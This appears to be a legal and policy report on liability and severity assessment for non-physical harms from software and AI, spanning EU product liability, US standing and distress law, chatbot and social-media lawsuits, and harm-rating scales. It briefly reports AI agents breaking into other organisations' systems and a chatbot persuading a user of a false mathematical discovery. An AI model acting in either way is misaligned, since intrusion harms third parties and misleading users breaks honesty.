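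Supporters of software licences tried to settle the matter through the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model state law. It would have confirmed that mass-market licences were generally binding, even if customers saw the terms only after paying, as long as they could return the software. UCITA began as a planned addition to the Uniform Commercial Code. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that sponsors the Code jointly with the Uniform Law Commission, withdrew in 1999, and the Commission approved the text alone. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general opposed it. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, while Iowa and several other states passed laws to shield their residents from it. The Commission stopped promoting UCITA in 2003. Its failure was of limited help to consumers because courts that followed *ProCD* were already enforcing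 such licences.

For a customer in Mortenson's position, tort law left financial losses to contract law, and the contract offered only a refund. Someone who had never dealt with the software company, such as a man whom a faulty program wrongly listed as a debtor, could not get even a refund.

### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules that date from 1985. Those rules defined a product as a movable thing and did not mention software, so lawyers disputed whether they covered it. The new Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

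The Directive also bars manufacturers from using licence terms or other contracts to limit or exclude their liability to victims, and it bars member states from capping that liability. A manufacturer that still controls its software is responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary security updates. If a hacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer remains liable in full. Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If this is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

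All of this applies only to certain kinds of damage:

| Kind of harm | Covered? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes | None by severity |
| Psychological harm | Yes | Must be medically recognised and certified, affect general health and possibly require treatment |
| Damage to property | Yes | Not the defective product itself, and not property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes | Not data used for work, even in part |
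| Pure economic loss | No | Other laws may apply |
| Privacy infringement or discrimination | No | Other laws may apply |

The Directive adds destroyed data to the kinds of damage victims can claim for, and makes explicit that personal injury includes psychological harm. It also abolishes a severity threshold. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant, points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of damage to their property.

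Data still receives less protection than physical property. A translator who uses one laptop for work and private life can claim for it if a defective heater starts a fire that destroys it, because she does not use it exclusively for work. But she cannot claim for an address book that she uses for both clients and friends if a defective program wipes it. The European Parliament and Council say they wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, a fear close to Cardozo's. The fear has some basis, since one bad update can wipe files on a million computers at once. But the total harm in such a case is large, and the rule excludes many of the claims because there would be so many of them.

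Even a valid claim for lost data may recover little money. A victim who can restore her files from a back-up at no cost may not have suffered a material loss, and family photographs with no back-up may have no market value. Their owner can claim for the distress of losing them only as far as national law allows. If there is no lost data or other covered damage, distress must amount to a recognised medical condition, so a chatbot user who develops clinical depression could have a claim, but one who only worries for a month could not.

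The exclusion of pure economic loss preserves the result in *East River* for consumers as well as businesses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if a defect injures someone or destroys private data, but not if the agent loses a customer's money. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves. The Directive's definition of a defect also limits liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, but one that does its job badly is not necessarily defective. A payroll program that fails to pay anyone may therefore not qualify as defective.

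The new Directive also keeps the distinction between charts and books. It does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of e-books or media files. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in 2021 that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The new Directive would cover an app that identifies mushrooms but not an e-book about them. Whether it covers a chatbot's written advice is open to argument, because the chatbot is software but its answer looks like information.

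The Directive preserves every right to compensation for the excluded harms under other laws. EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for breaches that harm them, so the omission of privacy is weak evidence that lawmakers underweighted it. The omission of financial loss is stronger evidence, because EU consumer law offers less. It entitles buyers of faulty software to have it fixed or to get a full or partial refund, but it leaves compensation for further losses to national law, where the claimant may have to prove fault or overcome a licence term. Businesses cannot claim for any loss under the Directive, so it would not have helped the airlines that cancelled flights in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

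### Progress in the member states

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

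Germany, one of the twelve, has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only in late October, and by 4 December there was still no government bill.

A country's delay in putting the Directive into national law matters to victims because they generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly when suing a private company. Judges there should interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, but an old statute that does not cover lost data may not allow that reading. Even without delay, claims will build up slowly because the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

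Countries have little freedom to offer more or less protection than the Directive does. One of the exceptions is compensation for non-material losses such as pain and suffering, which Reed Smith expects to keep varying between countries. The owner of a corrupted photo library could therefore receive compensation in one country and almost nothing for the same loss in another.

### The dispute over separate AI liability rules

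In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product rules, to cover fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would have applied to any loss that national law recognised, including some that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, but would not have created a right to compensation for new kinds of loss. A job applicant who suspected that a recruitment program had discriminated against her could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

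The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Ana-Maria Stanciuc's report *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She argued that if a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and did not need more regulation.

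Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir that the members who saw gaps in the law included Axel Voss, a centre-right German.

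The Product Liability Directive protects only natural persons and excludes purely financial losses, so it does not cover a business that loses money after someone else's AI agent breaks into its systems. That business is a better example for Van Sparrentak's case than her exploding charger, which damages bodies and property. The Directive will soon hold makers of AI systems to the same standard as charger makers for that kind of harm.

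Kokalari and Virkkunen's reply leaves that gap open. The AI Act requires companies to reduce risks and lets regulators fine them, which may prevent some break-ins, but it gives victims no right to compensation. They would have to rely on national law and prove whatever fault it requires, without the help the withdrawn directive would have offered.

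## When does the law treat distress and lost privacy as real injury?

Courts readily compensate distress that comes with a bodily injury. When distress comes alone, American courts usually require something more, such as physical danger, a serious mental illness or a deliberate wrong. Federal courts dismiss many lawsuits by people whose data is false or stolen if nobody has used it against them yet. Lawsuits over chatbots and social media have progressed further in court, though most allege a death or a mental illness.

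### Distress without a bodily injury

Someone burned by a defective heater can claim for fear and sleepless nights as well as for the burn. In the nineteenth century, courts seldom allowed a claim for fear alone. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), the horses pulling a streetcar stopped so close to a woman that she stood between their heads. They never touched her, but she fainted and later miscarried. New York's highest court rejected her claim, reasoning that people could easily fake such injuries and that allowing these claims would lead to a flood of lawsuits.

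Under this physical impact rule, a claimant could recover for fright only if something had touched her. Almost any contact was enough. In 1928 a Georgia court found it sufficient that a circus horse's droppings had landed in a spectator's lap. New York abandoned the rule in 1961 and most other states have done the same, but Florida still applies a version of it.

Many courts instead adopted the zone-of-danger rule, which allows claims by people whom the defendant's carelessness put at immediate risk of bodily harm. The U.S. Supreme Court chose it for railway workers in *Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall* (1994), which covered two men's claims. James Gottshall developed severe depression after he watched a colleague collapse and die on a hot day and the crew had to keep working near the body. Alan Carlisle, a train dispatcher, had a breakdown after long shifts in a stressful job. The Court rejected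 Carlisle's claim because overwork had not put him in immediate physical danger, and it told the lower court to reconsider Gottshall's. It limited claims this way because it was concerned about trivial suits, fraud that judges and juries could not detect, and unlimited and unpredictable liability.

Fraudulent claims are less of a worry with a chatbot than with a runaway horse, because the company usually has a record of every word, although the record cannot prove how the user felt. Unlimited liability is more of a worry. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 had a claim for distress, there would be more than 70,000 claimants. The zone-of-danger rule would limit liability by excluding nearly all of them, because a program that only displays text rarely puts anyone in immediate physical danger. It would exclude users who suffered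 a breakdown as well as those who were briefly upset.

Some courts have compensated people for distress caused by false information alone. Several long made an exception for telegrams that wrongly announced a death. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and hospital staff told her to inform her husband. She suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke up. California's highest court let the husband sue without any physical injury, as long as his distress was serious. Later California decisions limited the ruling to people the defendant owed a duty of care. Most states also let people recover for severe distress inflicted intentionally or recklessly through outrageous conduct, but a programmer's careless mistake would hardly ever qualify.

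### False records and stolen data

Federal courts in the United States can hear only genuine disputes. A claimant must therefore have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. If the claimant lacks standing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) set a strict test for injuries that have not happened yet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They argued that it would probably pick up their calls with clients and sources, and some had started to fly overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing to sue. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on guesses about whom the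 government would target and how. The surveillance was secret, so they could hardly have offered better proof. The Court also refused to count the cost of the flights, because people could otherwise create standing by spending money to avoid hypothetical dangers.

The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as grounds to sue, and lower courts disagreed about whether a data breach created one. In 2015 a federal appeals court let customers of the department store Neiman Marcus sue after hackers had exposed 350,000 payment cards and criminals had used 9,200 of them. Two years later, another appeals court ruled that patients of a veterans' hospital could not sue over a stolen laptop containing their records, because nothing showed that the thief had wanted the data.

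*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned false data. In 2011, a dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing his credit report. The report, from the credit agency TransUnion, flagged him as a potential match for a name on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The agency's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and others with the same alert, under a law that lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss.

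According to the law firm Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, the class had 8,185 members, and the justices decided by five votes to four that most of them could not sue. They reached different results for different claims:

| Claim | Who made it | Who had a concrete injury |
|---|---|---|
| False alert in a report that TransUnion sent to a third party | 1,853 people | All of them |
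| False alert in a file that TransUnion sent to nobody in the period | 6,332 people | None of them |
| Mailings to consumers in the wrong format | All 8,185 | Only Ramirez |

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the alerts to defamation, the old legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. A false alert in an unsent file was like an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, explains in its summary that the mere risk that TransUnion would send the file later did not give the 6,332 people standing. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes the ruling on the mailings, which had broken the law's format requirements.

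The jury had awarded each class member about $7,300, or over $60 million in total, but an appeals court had cut the total to about $40 million. At the reduced rate, the 6,332 stood to receive about $31 million. Four justices dissented. Clarence Thomas argued that violating a person's private legal right had historically been injury enough. He and Elena Kagan also thought the risk was real, because selling credit reports was TransUnion's business. It had sent out the reports of 23% of the class in only seven months.

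*TransUnion* allows suits over some intangible harms. The 1,853 had standing even if they had lost no money, and Kavanaugh listed the disclosure of private information among the intangible injuries that count. He left open whether distress at learning of a risk could itself be an injury. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court held that it could. The case concerned an employee whose data a criminal gang had published on the dark web. State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, so some people whom a federal judge turns away can still sue there.

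### Do courts misjudge privacy harm?

The law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron think courts often treat distress and lost privacy as real injury. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), they argued that a data breach injures people before any thief uses the data. Victims worry, watch their accounts and may put off applying for a mortgage. A thief can wait years to use the data, and victims may then be unable to show which of several breaches caused the fraud. If they have to wait for fraud before they can sue, they may therefore have no claim.

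Solove and Citron also pointed out that judges already compensate distress in privacy cases. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that invasions of privacy could cause mental pain "far greater than could be inflicted by mere bodily injury". American courts later began allowing victims to sue people who spy on them or publicise their private lives, without proof of financial loss or illness. These claims usually require deliberate and highly offensive conduct, so they seldom help when a company carelessly loses a file.

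*Privacy Harms* (2022) distinguishes seven types of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. It argues that courts dismiss many of these because each victim suffers only a little, even when there are millions of victims. It also argues that courts should not always require proof of harm, especially when a lawsuit is meant to deter companies from breaking the law.

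Researchers also struggle to find evidence of some privacy harms. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) studied 257 privacy incidents from news published in 2024, excluding data breaches. It generally required an article to state what harm had followed, but made exceptions for non-consensual explicit imagery, targeted advertising and mass surveillance, whose harms articles often did not describe concretely. Surveillance, for example, harms people by discouraging them from speaking or taking part in politics, and it is hard to observe what people did not do. These exceptions are reasonable for research, but the claimants in *Clapper* lost because they lacked the kind of proof that the study waived.

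Courts also have good reasons for caution. An award of $1,000 to each of ten million users comes to $10 billion, even if none of them lost anything. A company facing that sum might settle a weak case, and the lawyers might gain more than any client. Many breaches may also lead to no fraud. The US Government Accountability Office examined 24 large breaches in 2007 and found evidence of fraud after only four, although it warned that the source of stolen data is hard to trace. Kavanaugh also argued that, under the Constitution, elected officials rather than uninjured private claimants should decide how vigorously to enforce the law against companies.

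Judges are cautious about bodily risks as well. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a pipefitter for his fear of cancer after asbestos dust had covered him at work, because he had no symptoms of disease. In *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver and cannot claim damages for a crash that never happened. These comparisons count against the idea that courts single out informational harm. They are less convincing on the problem of tracing harm to its source, since it is usually clear which driver caused a crash.

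The fear of fraud and guesswork was also a weak reason to reject the 6,332 claims, because TransUnion's own files recorded who had a false alert and Congress had set the range of damages. That left the constitutional argument, which concerns who may enforce the law and does not depend on how bad a false terrorist alert is.

### Chatbots and the people who talk to them

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's fictional characters. Lawyers in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) described her suit as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Garcia argued that the company had made its chatbots seem human, designed them to keep children talking,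 and failed to warn parents.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas the characters expressed. This resembles the older distinction between a misleading aeronautical chart and a book about mushrooms. Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

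Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases, against the Raines' wishes. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Courts often decide that question when a party challenges the pleadings, but he froze such challenges until a coordinating judge took over.

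The original petition for coordination covered eight cases. Five concerned deaths, and in the other three Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks sued over their own injuries. All three alleged an "AI-related delusional disorder", and Madden and Irwin also alleged suicidal thoughts. Brooks's case is the clearest test of whether mental harm alone counts as injury. He had told *The New York Times* that ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Still, the lawyers told the court that all eight cases involved "serious physical and mental health injuries".

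In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and others over mental health harms. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported the same day that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

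Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They also complain of poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data, but most of their examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it. A state can usually prove deception without showing that anyone was physically hurt, so the choice of examples suggests that the states' lawyers expect bodily harm to persuade a court most, although any lawyer would be drawn to the worst cases.

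### The social media trials

Thousands of young people, school districts and states have accused social media companies of designing their services to be addictive. The companies have relied partly on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2023 two California judges let many of the claims proceed but disagreed about whether product liability law applied. Carolyn Kuhl, in the state court in Los Angeles, rejected strict product liability but allowed claims for negligence. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal court in Oakland, assessed the services feature by feature and held that some features, such as parental controls, could count as products.

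The first Los Angeles trial therefore concerned negligence. A young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and had suffered anxiety, depression and body-image problems. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles award was $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Jury selection for a second trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October.

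The states settled with Meta in August, during a trial in Oakland. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the company agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' use at night. Of this, $12 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends largely on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the claims of individuals and school districts continue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion.

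The settlement shows how American law can respond to small harms to many people. A teenager who loses an hour's sleep each night has little reason to sue, but a state can act for all the teenagers affected without proving that each became ill. The settlement does not establish a dollar value for distress, because the states also accused Meta of deceiving the public.

### Death, illness or distress

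| Case | Main harm alleged | Did the court treat the software as a product? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A boy's death | Yes, for the app's design | Settled |
| *Raine* and coordinated cases | Deaths and mental illness | Left open when the court coordinated them | 33 cases pending |
| First Los Angeles social media trial | A woman's mental illness | No, the claim was negligence | $6 million verdict, on appeal |
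| States' federal case against Meta | Harm to children's mental health, and deception | In part, for related private claims | Settled for up to $17.1 billion |

The deaths in *Garcia* and *Raine* helped the claimants by leaving no doubt that the injury was real. The parties could instead argue about whether the software was a product, whether its words were protected speech and what had caused the death. The Los Angeles verdict shows that a claimant can win before a jury without a death. The claimant there still had to prove serious harm to her mental health, and an appeal court may yet disagree with the verdict.

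None of these cases has rested on ordinary distress alone. That is only weak evidence that such a claim could never succeed, because lawyers paid from their clients' winnings will start with deaths and severe illness. The older rules on distress are better evidence. A person bruised by a careless driver can sue over even a slight bruise, but a person frightened by a careless company usually has to show physical danger or serious distress. The EU's new Product Liability Directive likewise sets no minimum for bodily injury but requires psychological harm to be medically recognised.

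Courts can defend a higher threshold for distress than for physical injury as a way to screen out false and trivial claims, since distress is harder to verify. But a diagnosis is a poor measure of severity. A mild phobia is listed in the psychiatric manuals, whereas weeks of terror over a false criminal record may not amount to any recognised illness.

A mother and her two children sued OpenAI in federal court in October 2026 over how the company acquired children's data, so they will probably have to satisfy *TransUnion*. They could argue that taking the data was itself an intrusion into their private lives, a kind of harm that Kavanaugh accepted as concrete. If the judge sees only a risk that someone will misuse the data later, their claim for damages is likely to fail.

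## How is severity measured in fields where physical injury is not the usual harm?

Specialists in cybersecurity, human rights and online safety all grade harm that involves no physical injury. Cybersecurity scales give fairly definite ratings, but they mostly measure damage to computer systems and organisations. Human rights methods focus on the people affected, including how many there are, but leave more to the assessor's judgement. In the UK, online services must rate the risks they create for users, and the regulator found problems with many of the first assessments.

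### Scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each software security flaw from 0 to 10. Software companies publish the scores, and their customers use them to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system.

The base score combines how easily someone could exploit a flaw with how much damage they could then do to a computer system. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that assessors rate three kinds of damage as high, low or none: loss of confidentiality, when an attacker reads data; loss of integrity, when an attacker alters data; and loss of availability, when an attacker stops the system from working.

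Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's effect on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as high (0.56), low (0.22) or none (0). For a flaw that affects a single system, the impact score is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]. Suppose a flaw in a clinic's website lets anyone on the internet read every patient's file but not change or delete it. C is 0.56 and I and A are 0, so the impact score is 3.6. The attack needs no password, no special conditions and no mistake by a user, so it gets the maximum of 3.9 for ease of exploitation. The total is 7.5, which counts as "high".

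In CVSS, severity means how much power a flaw gives an attacker over a system, not how much anyone suffers as a result. The score would still be 7.5 if the website held only lunch menus, or if it held the files of five million patients instead of fifty. A flaw that let anyone shut the website down but read none of its files would also score 7.5. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons, but the base score still describes the flaw, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using it alone to assess risk.

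This limit is reasonable for a score that a software company publishes once for all its customers, because the company cannot know what each customer keeps on its computers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification allows customers to adjust the score for their own circumstances, such as the importance of the flawed system. The security company Rapid7 (2023) points out that this takes time and resources that organisations might spend elsewhere. So the clinic may well rely on the unadjusted score.

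Version 4.0 also introduced a metric called Safety, which CERT/CC's *Safety* page defines using the consequence categories of IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems. Safety is "present" if the consequences would be marginal, critical or catastrophic, and "negligible" if they would fall into the lowest category. The metric belongs to a supplemental group, which FIRST says does not change the final score.

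When customers adjust the score, they can record a danger of serious injury, which can raise it. They have no similar adjustment for a leak that would ruin people's reputations. Rating confidentiality as especially important does not raise the score, because version 4.0 already assumes the highest importance unless they lower it. The adjustments therefore give slightly more weight to bodily harm, although the base score counts a leak as a loss of confidentiality and does not count injury.

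### Impact levels for government systems

US federal agencies use a scale that connects data losses more directly with harm to people. NIST's 2004 standard, *FIPS Publication 199*, has them rate the possible impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. These levels correspond to limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic effects on the agency's operations, on its assets or on individuals. Effects on individuals include losing privacy that they are legally entitled to.

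The examples for each level treat agencies and individuals differently. The definition of a moderate impact, reproduced on Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page, includes significant financial loss and significant harm to individuals that does not involve death or life-threatening injury. A high impact includes major financial loss, most naturally read as the agency's, or severe harm to individuals that involves death or life-threatening injury.

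Judging by these examples, a citizen's ruined career cannot reach the top level by itself, although an agency's financial loss can. An assessor could still rate the ruined career high under the general definition, because the details are only examples. But they are good evidence that the standard underweights such harm, since NIST wrote it for information systems and explicitly took privacy into account. The standard also sets no number of affected people for any level. A leak of one tax file and a leak of a million could both be rated moderate, though the larger leak would probably do the agency more damage.

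### The cost of a cyber attack

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates whole events instead of individual flaws. RUSI's *Recording* of the Centre's launch describes it as an independent non-profit that the insurance industry set up. A committee of experts rates each event from one to five. According to The Independent's *UK to get new cyber attack severity rating system*, the Centre considers events that affect several organisations and could cost more than £100 million.

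The UK's CMC categorises a cyber incident by how many organisations lost at least £1,000 and by their total losses. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reports that an event reaches Category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs them over £5 billion. The total includes losses from interrupted business, attack response and extortion, but not regulatory fines or apology payments.

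In April 2025, criminals attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for several weeks, and some Co-op shops ran short of food. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, the Centre treated the attacks as one Category 2 event, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. Co-op later confirmed that the attackers had copied the personal data of all 6.5 million members. If they had copied no data but caused the same business losses, the event would still have been in Category 2.

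Financial loss alone can reach the highest level on this scale, and many small losses are added together. But the scale counts only organisations' losses. It excludes fines and apology payments, which are among the few business costs that might reflect harm to customers. The scale's likely uses help explain this choice. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that insurers could use the categories to state which events a policy covers, and for that they mainly need to know what an event cost their policyholders.

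### Scale, scope and irremediability

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge the severity of an impact on people by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the impact is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least as good as the one they had before. An impact can be severe on any one of these grounds.

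Severity depends on how grave the impact is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo, none of which requires a physical injury. If a company accidentally publishes the psychiatric records of 5,000 patients, the impact is grave, affects many people and is almost impossible to undo. A payroll failure that leaves 10,000 workers unpaid affects more people but is easier to put right. Because the number of people affected is part of severity, an assessor cannot lower the rating by treating each worker's missed pay as a separate failure.

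The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts this test to AI. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance for companies and public bodies. Its four parts are an initial analysis of the system and its setting, consultation with people the system may affect, a fuller assessment, and a plan to reduce the harm. Assessors can stop after the initial analysis if they find that any impact is insignificant or unlikely.

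In HUDERIA, scope includes how many people an impact affects and how long it lasts. Assessors should also consider cumulative effects, including those that arise when other systems do similar work, and what proportion of a group a system harms. For example, a program that allocates public benefits may affect a large share of people on low incomes but few others. Reversibility depends partly on the victim, since some people need more help than others to recover from the same loss.

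The Council of Europe suggests that assessors consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. This addresses small losses that nobody adds together, but it does not specify how many slight harms are as bad as one grave harm. Assessors can choose a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or a purely qualitative judgement, so two agencies could agree on every fact about a benefits program and still rate it differently.

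### A rejected job applicant

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, try to make such judgements more specific. They complain that many existing methods define severity with near-synonyms such as "gravity" and "magnitude". They treat interference with a right as a matter of degree. Staring at a woman in a crowd interferes slightly with her privacy, and filming her there interferes more. Filming her in her living room through an open window is worse, and filming her on the toilet is worse still. Most people would probably accept this order, although nobody in the example is injured or loses money.

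Malgieri and Santos propose three groups of criteria, which cover the breach of the law, people's perception of it, and its consequences for their lives. The assessor rates each criterion low, medium or high. One of their examples is an AI recruitment system that has learned from biased data and rejects qualified candidates because of their surname, race or gender. Suppose that it runs for a year and wrongly rejects 200 people, including a woman who then spends six months out of work. Malgieri and Santos do not rate the case themselves, but an assessor might do so like this:

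| Group | Criterion | Facts of the case | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Seriousness in law | Discrimination in hiring | High |
| Breach | Reversibility | The company has filled the jobs | High |
| Breach | Duration | One year | Medium |
| Breach | Scope | Everyone who applied to one company | Medium |
| Breach | Number of laws broken | Equality law and perhaps data protection law | High |
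| Perception | Society | Wide disapproval of such discrimination | High |
| Perception | Affected groups | A long history of similar treatment | High |
| Perception | Individual | The woman may never learn why she failed | Low |
| Consequences | Money | Six months' pay | Medium |
| Consequences | Time | A longer job search and a complaint | Medium |
| Consequences | Number of people | 200 | Medium |
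| Consequences | Reversibility | She finds another job, perhaps a worse one | Medium |
| Consequences | Well-being | Distress and a lost career opportunity | Medium |

Malgieri and Santos want a person to judge the case as a whole rather than add the ratings together. Either medium or high would be defensible here, so the method gives a wrongful decision a substantial rating even when it causes no bodily harm.

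The list is long enough that the lost job appears under several criteria, so an assessor could count it more than once. Malgieri and Santos acknowledge a similar problem with counting the laws broken. A company that doesn't tell people they can withdraw consent to the use of their data may breach four provisions of EU data protection law that all serve the same purpose. Perceptions can also mislead, because the rejected woman may feel no grievance if nobody tells her about the bias. Consulting experts helps, but Malgieri and Santos worry that experts may present political choices as science.

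The method also starts from a breach of a legal rule. It therefore suits hiring discrimination, which EU law forbids, better than a manipulative chatbot conversation that breaks no clear rule. The assessor could still count public perception against the chatbot, but would have little to enter under the first group of criteria.

In *Scalable Capital* (2024), one of the rulings that Malgieri and Santos cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage when courts decide compensation under data protection law. The case arose after thieves copied the personal data of a trading app's customers. The decision prevents courts from automatically ranking physical injury higher, but it does not make the two kinds of harm equal in every case, and a judge can still award very little for a minor worry.

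### Online services that rate themselves

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social media, search and similar services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risk from content harmful to children. Under Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles*, providers rate the risk of each of 18 kinds of illegal content as high, medium, low or negligible. These kinds include terrorism, fraud, intimate image abuse and the encouragement of suicide.

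These ratings combine likelihood with impact. A provider may rate the impact as high if the content would severely affect even a few people, or if it could affect many. Having more than 7 million monthly UK users suggests a high rating, and having 700,000 to 7 million suggests a medium one. Ofcom treats a large audience as weaker evidence than a substantial amount of illegal content on the service. It tells providers not to apply the table mechanically, and to choose the higher level if the evidence is inconclusive.

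Intimate image abuse can therefore get the highest rating without any bodily harm. Fraud is also on the list, but Ofcom defines the harm from illegal content as psychological or physical. Read literally, this definition would mean that a provider should consider how badly a fraud distressed its victims but ignore how much money they lost.

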